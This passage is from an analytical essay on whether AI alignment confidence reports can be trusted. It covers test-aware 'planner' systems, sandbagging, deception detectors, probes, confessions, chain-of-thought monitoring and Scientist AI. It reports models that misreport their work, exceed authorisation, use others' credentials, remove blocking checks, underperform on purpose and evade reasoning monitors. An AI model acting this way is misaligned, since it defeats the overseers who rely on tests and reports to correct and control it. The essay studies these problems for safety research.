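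A separate predictor might have no reason to lie, but if it bases its estimate on behaviour in tests, a deceptive system can still shape that evidence. Suppose developers build 1,000 systems, of which 900 are aligned and 100 are misaligned. All the aligned systems pass the safety tests. Misaligned systems that plan around the tests (planners) also always pass, while other misaligned systems pass 5% of the time. The table shows how strongly a pass indicates that a system is aligned.

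| Planners among the 100 misaligned systems | Misaligned systems that pass, on average | Aligned share of all systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 14.5 | 98.4% |
| 50 | 52.5 | 94.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 90.0% |

A predictor that had learned only from weak systems, none of them planners, would assign a 99.4% chance of being aligned to every system that passed the tests. For stronger systems, with 50 planners among the 100 misaligned ones, the correct figure would be 94.5%. In the last row, passing the tests provides no evidence of alignment, because the chance that a system is aligned is 90% both before testing and after it passes.

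A predictor that was somehow given the expected proportion of planners could report 94.5% and be perfectly calibrated. But like System A after rescaling, it would have no discrimination, because it would give the same figure to an aligned system and to a planner. To tell them apart, developers need evidence that differs between the two.

Human assessors are better placed when they have evidence the system doesn't control. They can examine how its developers trained it, limit what it can reach, keep some tests secret and investigate incidents after release. But they increasingly work with AI systems that write code and analyse results for them. Critch and Krueger compare people in this position to busy executives whose advisers might mislead them by accident or on purpose. thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of how a model might alter the code or results of an evaluation or give researchers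 misleading accounts of experiments. Assessors could mistake such interference for ordinary work.

Companies also assess products they want to sell. To provide an outside check, OpenAI agreed to let staff of Transluce, an AI research organisation, work at its offices for six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), the staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to exploit flaws in the reward. This is a sensible target because human assessors who trust a weak test will make the same mistake as a predictor that learned from it.

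### A question without a track record

Whoever reports on whether a system is aligned has very little to calibrate the answer against. Weather forecasters can compare their probabilities with the next day's weather, but there is no date by which we can know whether a system is aligned. A system that behaves well for a year may be aligned, or it may not yet have had an opportunity to misbehave that it considered worth taking.

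Waiting longer would help only if there were many comparable systems. If developers released a series of near-prepotent systems, each with a 99% report, and people could somehow tell whether each report was right, it would take 29 correct reports in a row to rule out, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of 90% or lower. Showing that the rate was at least 99% would take about 300. By the definition of prepotence, humanity might not be able to reverse even the first failure.

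Developers can get a track record by asking narrower questions. They might predict how often a model will ignore a warning or exceed its permissions during its first month of use, then count how often it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such method, which forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating use with the company's internal Codex traffic. These forecasts are easier to score, and a developer whose forecasts were regularly too optimistic would find out.

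But the simulations can fail in the way this section has described. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that a model may notice inconsistencies in the simulated tool replies and change its behaviour, even when the simulation starts from real conversations. A good record on frequent, minor misbehaviour also can't by itself support a claim about rare, catastrophic misbehaviour. A system might respect every small restriction because breaking one would gain it nothing.

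### What developers report now

Developers already make release decisions without a calibrated probability of alignment. Some use a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Li and colleagues describe tests as the main evidence for safety cases across the industry. They argue that if a model can easily recognise the tests, a safety case built on them must allow for the possibility that the model behaves differently in use.

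A safety case is easier to criticize than a bare probability because its assumptions can be written down. Critch and Krueger point out that engineers who build a bridge or launch a rocket test the parts and also write out an argument from physics, so that others can find the assumptions that would cause a disaster if they were false. A safety case can include the assumption that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which critics can then challenge. A report of "99% safe" may depend on the same assumption even if it appears nowhere in the report.

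OpenAI also publishes ratings in words. According to thezvi, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity and "High" in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol received the same ratings, except that it did not reach "High" in self-improvement. The ratings cover what a model could do and which safeguards it needs, not whether it is aligned. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for them either, because "High" is not a probability.

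Even ability ratings depend on the model trying its best. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on one group of biology tests, while the outside testers Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed, whether deliberately or not. This is only a guess, and the results could differ for ordinary reasons because the testers used different methods. If the guess were right, developers would have underestimated what the system could do, and the danger would include what Critch and Krueger call unrecognized prepotence.

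The same system card shows why unchanged test scores can be hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. The scores alone can't establish this, since a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. But the same scores are weaker evidence of safety when the model is more aware of being tested.

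### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of how the model had behaved in tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority or on how it reported its work to users.

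Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at handling complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Jain described how hard it is to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards finished tasks may therefore encourage some of the behaviour that the safety tests caught.

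This case is good evidence that deceptive reports are a practical problem. It also shows that a safety assessment can detect them and that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost as a result. It doesn't show that the model planned to deceive the testers, since a model can misreport its work without meaning to deceive anyone. The testers caught false statements that they could compare with the model's actions, but they had no similar way to check a statement about what it would do after release.

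### How serious the problem may be

One can reasonably argue that planned deception will not ruin confidence reports, because it may be rare, people may be able to detect it, or training may remove it.

The evidence that planned deception is rare comes mainly from the behaviour of current systems. A model that planned to look safe should behave better in tests than in use, but Hsu and Arnesen found that all six of their models behaved worse in tests. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the private notes agreed with the stated confidence in at least 79% of the cases where both contained a number. If no systems plan deception, as in the first row of the table above, passing the tests raises the chance that a system is aligned from 90% to 99.4%, and a calibrated report of that chance is useful.

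But rare planners can make up most of the remaining danger. In the second row, only ten of the 1,000 systems are planners, yet they account for ten of the 14.5 misaligned systems that pass. Better tests of the same kind could remove the other 4.5, but the aligned share of passing systems would not rise above 98.9%. Whether this is good enough depends on what happens if the report is wrong. A 1.1% chance of releasing a misaligned system might be acceptable for a chatbot, but it would be an enormous risk for a prepotent system. We also can't tell from current models how common planners will be among much more capable ones.

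Deception may also be detectable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) sets out three ways of finding misbehaviour: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which AI agents with a large amount of computation search for a model's faults. According to Infobae, these agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records without telling the user. Several methods together are harder to evade than one, because a system that plans deception would have to behave well under all of them, including in real use, where monitoring continues after the tests have ended.

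Auditors can count only the deception they find, so it is difficult to measure how much they miss. Monitoring a prepotent system during use may also come too late. thezvi accepts that monitors who see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage, but doubts that this will last. Better methods for detecting lies, or predictors built without goals of their own, might give assessors evidence that a system planning deception can't control.

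The third possibility is to train the deception away. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will look for the cause and keep the same base model, using reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This could work well. If a system doesn't distinguish between claims people can check and claims they can't, rewarding honesty on the first should also make it more honest on the second.

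A system that does make this distinction could instead learn to be honest only when someone can check. Both outcomes would produce the same good test results, so developers would need other evidence to tell them apart. Evaluation awareness, which has been increasing, makes the second outcome easier to learn. The GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI's first after GPT-6.1 Astra, give little reassurance. OpenAI published their system card about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1, and they still left out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra had.

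## Whether detecting deception can make the reports trustworthy

As a remedy, Critch and Krueger suggest using other transparency tools to detect a plan to deceive the assessors. A tool that could do this would give the assessors evidence that good test results can't provide.

How much a deception detector would help depends on how many planners it catches. Suppose 1,000 systems have passed their safety tests, of which 900 are aligned and 100 are planners. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of the aligned systems and the developers discard every system it flags, 855 aligned systems remain.

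| Share of planners the detector flags | Planners left | Aligned share of the systems left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 90.0% |
| 20% | 80 | 91.4% |
| 80% | 20 | 97.7% |
| 99% | 1 | 99.9% |

A detector that flags planners no more often than aligned systems leaves the aligned share at 90%, where it started. One that catches 80% of planners would justify a report of 97.7%, but only if the developers know that it catches 80%. If they measured that 80% on laboratory models built to lie, but the detector caught only 20% of real planners, they would report 97.7% when the correct figure was 91.4%.

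### Training models to be honest

In November 2025, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic compared many techniques for making models honest and detecting their lies (*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*). They used five settings in which a Claude model makes statements it appears to believe are false. They call any such statement a lie, whether or not the model means to mislead anyone.

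| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Gives false answers when its assigned role puts pressure on it to lie | It answers truthfully without the pressure |
| Harm Pressure | Chooses wrong answers when the user seems to intend harm | It chooses the right ones when the question is neutral |
| Password Lock | Does badly at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password | It solves the same problems with the password |
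| Secret Side Constraint | Follows an encrypted instruction but denies knowing about it | It obeys the instruction |
| Hidden goal | Exploits biases in the models that score its answers, and denies having such a goal | Some unusual prompts make it reveal the goal |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 lies in the MASK and Harm Pressure settings without any special training. In the other three settings, researchers had trained the model to lie or conceal something.

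Wang and colleagues let the tools learn only from unrelated material, with no labelled examples of these settings, because honesty matters most where people can't check the answers. Assessors of a new kind of AI system would face much the same limit.

Further training on examples of a model admitting to deception worked best for making the models more honest. In one example, a model is told to play down serious faults in cars, and it admits this when a user asks about its goals. This training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that called for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated material, such as code, helped much less, so the improvement did not come simply from the models forgetting how to lie.

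With both honesty training and prompting, honesty rates were near or above 80% for MASK, Harm Pressure and Secret Side Constraint. The model with the hidden goal improved least, reaching 36% with honesty training alone and 10% with prompting alone. This setting is the closest to asking a system whether it is safe, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because the researchers couldn't be sure how much information the model had about its own goal.

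Wang and colleagues tried to detect lies by quoting a model's statements back to it and asking whether they contained falsehoods. This simple method had an average AUROC of 0.82. Honesty training and prompting raised it to 0.88. Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity to make it more honest, scored only 0.54.

Asking the models worked partly because they did not defend their lies. Researchers had trained some of them to lie, but not to keep up the lie when someone asked about it in a different context. A planner would have good reason to keep it up. Wang and colleagues take their result as some evidence that consistent lying does not easily arise by default, but they put little effort into building models that lie consistently.

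They also warn that their results are limited because they used artificial settings and a broad definition of lying to get clear cases. Even then, they could not always be confident of their labels. In the Password Lock setting, for example, they had the model continue the conversation as the user. This simulated user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions, but also to 40% of the right ones.

In most settings the detectors flagged about 5% of replies to ordinary questions, and some of those replies contained errors. Wang and colleagues think, with considerable doubt, that many of the detectors may be good enough to search old conversations for lies. Searching old conversations is much easier than clearing a system for release, because someone can read the flagged conversations and discard the false alarms.

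### Reading a model's internal states

The AI safety organisation FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) that developers shouldn't rely on black-box tools, which use only what a model writes. Its researchers trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and to deny having any hidden goal. The model still denied it when the researchers told it that models which conceal goals are destroyed, but admitted it when they gave it a password. An assessor who questioned it without the password would have got only denials.

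Another of the organisation's models judged whether replies were safe. It was right about nearly all of them, but it approved dangerous replies about biological weapons if it had written them itself, even though nobody told it which replies were its own. Developers who use one copy of a system to monitor another could face the same problem.

White-box tools read a model's internal activity instead, usually with probes like the ones Goodfire used as rewards. FAR.AI reasons that a model that deceives people only when it can get away with it must keep track of the truth and of its own deception. A probe might find this information even if none of the model's answers reveal it. A probe also has no goals, so it can't collude with the model, and it doesn't have to be as capable as the model it monitors.

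In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% on versions of these models trained to reason. Deception may therefore become easier to detect as models become more capable, though the largest model in the study had only 14 billion parameters.

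A linear probe detects a pattern along one direction in a model's internal activity. Boxo and colleagues removed each direction they found and searched again, identifying about 20 directions that carried information about deception in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. So many signals might be hard for a model to erase. But if different kinds of deception leave different signals, a probe trained on one kind could miss another.

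Wang and colleagues had less success. Their probes did poorly on MASK and on the model with the hidden goal, perhaps partly because the researchers had to train them on unrelated true and false statements. The researchers stopped working on the probes, although they accept that more development might have helped. They did find an internal feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that marks the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and it identified every lie in the Harm Pressure setting. But they knew to use this feature only because they understood how the model was lying, which assessors of a new system would not know in advance.

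### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) presents an early proof of concept for rewarding models that admit misconduct. After finishing a task, the model writes a confession that lists what a good answer should have done and whether its own answer did so. A second model, the judge, rewards the confession only for honesty. Confessing doesn't reduce any reward the model got by cheating on the task.

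A model could also try to deceive the judge, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, expect honesty to be the easier way to earn the reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, it will learn to cheat. A false confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But an honest confession only has to show how the model cheated, which is easy to write and check. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time, they will earn more reward on average than false ones.

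The OpenAI researchers tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. They asked a model to write sentences of particular lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whether or not the sentence had twelve words. The judge became worse at noticing when an answer broke the rules. Yet the confessions, which the same judge scored, rose to nearly 100% accuracy during training.

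In follow-up tests, training made models more likely to admit bad behaviour in most cases. The apparent exception was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In this test, a score above 50% would stop the model from being deployed. After training, models often admitted giving wrong answers but left out that they did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. But safety assessors most need to know why the model gave wrong answers.

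Confessions seem best suited to misconduct that leaves evidence. A plan to misbehave after release may leave none, so the judge can't tell a true denial from a false one. As with the penalty for false confidence reports, a system might also value its deployment more than the reward for confessing honestly. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to everything it is asked about but not reveal problems people didn't think to ask about.

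An important practical advantage of the method is that the judge doesn't need to know the right answers, so developers can reward confessions throughout ordinary training. The model then has less opportunity to learn that honesty earns rewards only in special safety exercises.

Developers can also look for plans in a model's chain of thought. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) notes that the most sophisticated known cases of deception by language models relied on written reasoning. Future models may be able to plan more without writing anything down, write in a code that monitors can't read, or reason in a form other than language. In September 2026 OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor through its chain of thought.

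Confessions could partly make up for this loss, since they also work on models that don't write out their reasoning. But in Barak and colleagues' first comparison, monitors given confessions often did worse than those given the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some tests.

### Where the known examples would come from

With all of these tools, developers can trust a safety report only if they can trust the detector behind it, and they can trust the detector only if someone has tested it on known cases of deception. To identify those cases, the testers need another reliable way to detect deception, which would itself need testing. This regress is worst for near-prepotent systems, because there may be no earlier system of similar ability to test the detector on, and successful deceptions will not be labeled as deception in the test data.

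Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack suitable examples of strategic deception, even for current models. In strategic deception, a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Much apparent deception is simpler. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think.

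It is often hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive or has just learned a habit that looks deceptive. In one experiment, a model wrote summaries of loan applications and earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Finding out would require further experiments on how its behaviour changed with circumstances.

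A model may also give a false answer because it is playing a role. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer but added descriptions of the agent's stiff posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI researcher. MASK would label the answer as dishonest even if the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone. This possibility also makes MASK less convincing as one of Anthropic's five settings.

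In other cases the prompt seems to change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. If Gemini believed the claim, a good lie detector should not have flagged it.

Researchers could label examples by reading the model's chain of thought, but they would then mislabel as honest any deception that the model didn't mention there. A detector that did well on those labels might catch only the deception that people could already find by reading the chain of thought.

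Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show whether a probe trained on simple lies also works on strategic ones, and that developers would want evidence that it does before they stopped an expensive release because of a probe's warning. They don't claim that detectors will fail, and such a probe might work well.

### What could break the regress

Using several detectors would help a lot if they made independent mistakes. In the example at the start of this section, one detector that caught 80% of planners raised the aligned share to 97.7%. A second detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave about 812 aligned systems and only four planners, for an aligned share of 99.5%. If the second detector missed the same 20 planners as the first, the share would be 97.6%, slightly worse than with one detector, because the second would discard only aligned systems.

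The existing methods may not fail independently. Honesty training, confessions and asking a model to judge its own statements all rely on what the model writes, so a system that lied consistently could defeat all three. A probe is more likely to fail for different reasons. But to measure how often a probe and a confession fail on the same planners, researchers would need known planners, which leads to the same regress.

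It may also be hard for a model to change the internal signals that reveal its deception. FAR.AI believes this is true in ordinary reinforcement learning, because models depend on their internal representations and usually become less capable if training suppresses them. It reports that models in its experiments made surprisingly little progress towards evading probes. If such signals also stayed the same as models became more capable, researchers could learn much more about strong systems from tests on weak ones.

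A deceptive model may not always contain such a signal, though. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often make discovered attacks without representing the idea internally. Similarly, a model might deceive people whenever its calculations favoured doing so, without any common internal pattern. FAR.AI's experiments also tested pressure from training, and a system that deliberately tried to hide its thoughts from a probe might hide them better than the models in those experiments did.

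Researchers can also create known examples by training models to deceive, then give these models to testers who don't know what to look for. FAR.AI describes two such exercises, one run by Anthropic, in which teams that could see only the models' outputs failed to find the problem. These failures are strong evidence, since a tool that misses artificial deception will probably miss real deception too. A success would be weaker evidence, because the tool might have detected a trained reflex or a side effect of the training. Smith and colleagues doubt that training a model to lie more often usually makes it lie strategically.

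Repeating such exercises on each new generation of models would show whether detectors were keeping up. If they were, developers would have some reason to expect them to work on the next generation too. This is probably the most practical way to weaken the regress, but developers would still be extrapolating from earlier models to each new one. To account for that, they would have to report a lower probability of safety than the detector's past record suggested.

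### A predictor with no goals

One could instead try to build an assessor that has no reason to deceive anyone. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. It could estimate the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. That estimate would be a calibrated confidence report from a separate predictor.

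Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has since founded a nonprofit in Montreal, LawZero, to develop the idea. In July 2026 its researchers published a formal argument that such a predictor would be safe. The design that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe works as follows:

1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. A measurement can count as a fact, but a flat-Earth article becomes a record that a certain source made certain claims. The predictor therefore learns to explain what people write rather than to imitate it.
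2. The predictor learns to estimate P(statement | data), the probability that a statement is true given all the data and some broad initial assumptions.
3. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. It can learn that a certain forecast would cause a panic, but it never earns anything by causing or preventing one.
4. Separate code, which people can inspect, decides what to release. It withholds a prediction if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

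Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues limit this risk with the formula

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in any group, and training could make dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the risk would be at most one in a million.

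Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many false predictions that fit together, a pattern random errors would hardly ever produce. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards that pattern.

The formula is easy to prove, but it is difficult to show that C and R are small for a real neural network. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but have not measured them. To measure them directly, researchers would have to recognise dangerous predictors, including ones that gave accurate answers in every test. The regress would return, but it would be milder because the predictor's training would give people some reason to trust it before any test. LawZero has proposed experiments to check the assumptions.

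Even an honest predictor may lack the evidence to tell planners from aligned systems. It may also contain knowledge that it can't express in words. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepted that such a system might withhold knowledge but claimed that it would not lie. If he is right, assessors could trust a confident warning, but they couldn't treat the lack of a warning as a sign of safety.

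### Turning the predictor into an agent

The main objection is that someone could easily turn a good predictor into a capable agent. A short program could have the predictor estimate what would happen after each of a thousand possible actions, carry out the one most likely to achieve some goal, and repeat. The predictor would still have no goals, but the combined system would pursue one. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't rule this out, and their argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse either.

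Developers would also have strong commercial reasons to do it. The interviewer Rob Wiblin says the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that "the world wants agents".

Bengio replies in part that the agent's goals would be in code that people can inspect, and that the predictor would check each action for harm. He later went further in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, saying that the same kind of mathematics can be used to train an agent with similar guarantees. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such extensions as current research. According to Wiblin, critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice, and think it may arrive too late because the most capable models are improving so quickly and are so expensive to match.

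The reply is reasonable for developers who worry about hidden goals and are willing to keep the safety check. It does not help with developers who remove the check or give the agent a harmful goal, and a more accurate predictor would make their agents more capable. This danger does not depend on calibration methods failing, because the predictor's reports could remain honest and well calibrated.

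## When faster development outweighs the safety gained

Calibration research can be worth doing even if it speeds up the development of dangerous systems and its methods may not work on them, as long as it removes more risk than it adds. The small model below uses invented numbers to illustrate what that comparison depends on.

### A break-even point for the research

Research on a safety method does net harm when

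h·a + (1 − p)·f > p·b

The letters stand for:

- a: the months by which the research brings near-prepotent systems forward
- h: the risk of catastrophe that each month of lost preparation adds, in percentage points
- p: the probability that the method works on near-prepotent systems
- f: the risk that false security adds if the method doesn't work, in percentage points
- b: the risk that the method removes if it does work, in percentage points

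The left side is the expected harm and the right side is the expected benefit. They are equal when

p = (h·a + f) / (b + f)

Suppose that each lost month adds 0.2 points of risk, that the research speeds up development by half a month, and that a working method removes 2 points. If nobody would trust a method that didn't work, f is zero. The speed-up then adds 0.1 points, and the research is worth doing if p is above 5%. If misplaced trust would add 1 point of risk, the break-even probability rises to about 37%. Speed alone would raise it that far only if the research brought near-prepotent systems forward by about 3.7 months instead of half a month, so with these numbers false security matters much more than speed.

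The model leaves out some benefits. Calibration may prevent accidents with weaker systems or lead researchers to a better method, and a gain of only 0.1 points from these would cancel the harm from the speed-up. Others may also have been about to publish the same method, in which case a is only how much earlier the first project publishes it.

In practice, p and f are also linked. Planned deception would lower p by making a confidence report less likely to work, and raise f by making its failures harder to notice.

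### How much RLHF sped up development

The best-known attempt to estimate *a* for a real safety method concerns RLHF, which trains models on people's preferences and helped turn language models into useful assistants. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano defends the work he did on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and the start of 2021.

Christiano argues that researchers need a basic solution before they can study how it fails. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI systems on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in the deeper problems of doing so. RLHF also made it easier to produce realistic examples of those problems, such as models that mislead the people who rate them. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other, use many of the same parts as RLHF.

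He expected simple versions of RLHF to run into serious difficulties and perhaps fail completely, because people can't always judge the consequences of what a system does. His defence therefore relies mostly on the indirect benefit that the formula above leaves out. Calibration researchers could defend their work in the same way, but they would have to name the better method they expect it to lead to.

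As for speeding up AI development, Christiano thinks RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thinks others would have developed RLHF once it became valuable. He considers it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

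In a footnote he added later, he guesses "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made this estimate controversial. A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The critic said that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and that this had advanced AI development as much as an extra $10 billion of investment.

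In replies that are evidently his, Christiano attributed the success to a free, simple chat interface and to the public not having noticed how much models had improved. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of the total, and Christiano was willing to accept an effect of that size. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly into building general AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

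The table puts speed-ups in this range into the model, keeping the other invented numbers the same.

| Speed-up | Break-even p, no false security | Break-even p, false security adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 1% | 34% |
| 4 weeks | 9% | 39% |
| 8 weeks | 18% | 46% |
| 16 weeks | 37% | 58% |

The dispute over how much calibration research speeds up AI development matters a great deal if nobody would trust a method that failed. But if misplaced trust would add one percentage point of risk, a method needs at least a one-in-three chance of working to avoid increasing risk overall, even if it doesn't speed up development at all.

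Neither side had a clean test of what RLHF contributed. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount, but other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might have changed more than the training method.

The critic's example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, also known as Sydney. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, because it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not.

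A commenter in this discussion guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide what to release based largely on the bad ones. Calibrated confidence also helps mainly by preventing serious mistakes. If the commenter is right, calibration could speed up product releases considerably even if it barely changes average test scores.

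### A method that works may still do harm

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen criticises RLHF more broadly. He writes that it made chatbots polite enough for users, governments and the media to accept, and that ChatGPT's success then helped start a race towards artificial superintelligence. He calls such work "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it themselves to sell their products. Markets fund much less of other kinds of safety, such as stopping dangerous technologies from spreading.

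Nielsen's main concern is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever used it, whether or not the system stayed under human control. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and criminals could adapt the techniques that keep a consumer product well behaved to produce the behaviour they wanted instead. A safety method could therefore work as intended and still leave most of the danger in place.

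In the model, this argument is a reason to lower b rather than p. With a speed-up of half a month and no false security, a method that removes less than 0.1 points of risk does net harm even if it is certain to work. Critch and Krueger's warning about calibration does not cover this case.

Nielsen accepts that alignment work reduces some risks but doesn't estimate how much of the total danger comes from loss of control. Anyone who thinks loss of control accounts for most of it will set b much higher and reach a different conclusion from the same facts. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere. Calibration research could do either, since a company could use it to sell a more dependable product and a regulator could use it to check the company's safety forecasts.

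### The cost across safety research as a whole

RLHF is a single, unusually successful method. In 2023 a LessWrong post, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, started a wider debate about safety research that advances capabilities. The post, evidently written by staff at the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI should demand overwhelming evidence, not just a plausible argument, before speeding up public progress towards such AI.

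They gave three main reasons for this high bar. People can gain money and prestige by finding arguments for building more capable AI, so convincing arguments of that kind will appear whether or not they are right. A single group can also advance capabilities without anyone else's agreement, so some group will probably do so too readily. Finally, if every safety researcher dismissed their own contribution to faster development as something that would have happened anyway, the contributions could add up.

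Rohin Shah, who had worked at CHAI and on DeepMind's alignment team, evidently wrote one of the replies. He doubted that these incentives had much effect on safety researchers, many of whom are uncomfortable contributing to AI progress and gain status among their peers by avoiding it.

Another commenter tried to calculate the cost. The estimate multiplies three factors:

1. A is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. The commenter used 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
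2. B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities, compared with what they would achieve if they worked on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10%.
3. C is how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The commenter guessed 10, on the grounds that safety research is only one of many useful preparations that a faster schedule cuts short.

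To see why the factors multiply, suppose that safety researchers advance their own field by one month. They also advance capabilities by A × B months. If A and B are both 10%, that is a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. Each month of capability progress does as much harm as C months of safety progress do good, so if C is 10, the side effects cancel 0.01 × 10, or 10%, of the value of the safety work. If A is 1% instead, they cancel 1%.

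The commenter's final estimate was about 1%, because capability research is only part of what brings powerful AI closer. Better chips, experience with products and the training of new engineers also contribute.

On these figures, refusing to work on certain topics would do far more harm than it prevented. The commenter guessed that if safety researchers avoided 30% of possible topics, they would do at least two to four times as much damage as by scaling down work on every topic. The researchers who moved would crowd into the remaining topics, where each extra person adds less.

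B is the weakest part of the estimate. The commenter accepted that many people in AI safety would put it closer to 100%, and some would say that good alignment work advances capabilities ten times as much as direct capabilities work. The table shows how the downside changes if C stays at 10.

| B | Cost when A is 1% | Cost when A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% of the value of safety work | 10% |
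| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

The estimate is also an average over all safety research, but a researcher has to judge a single project. B can be high for a project that fixes a fault keeping companies from selling their products, and near zero for one that produces a test only safety assessors would use.

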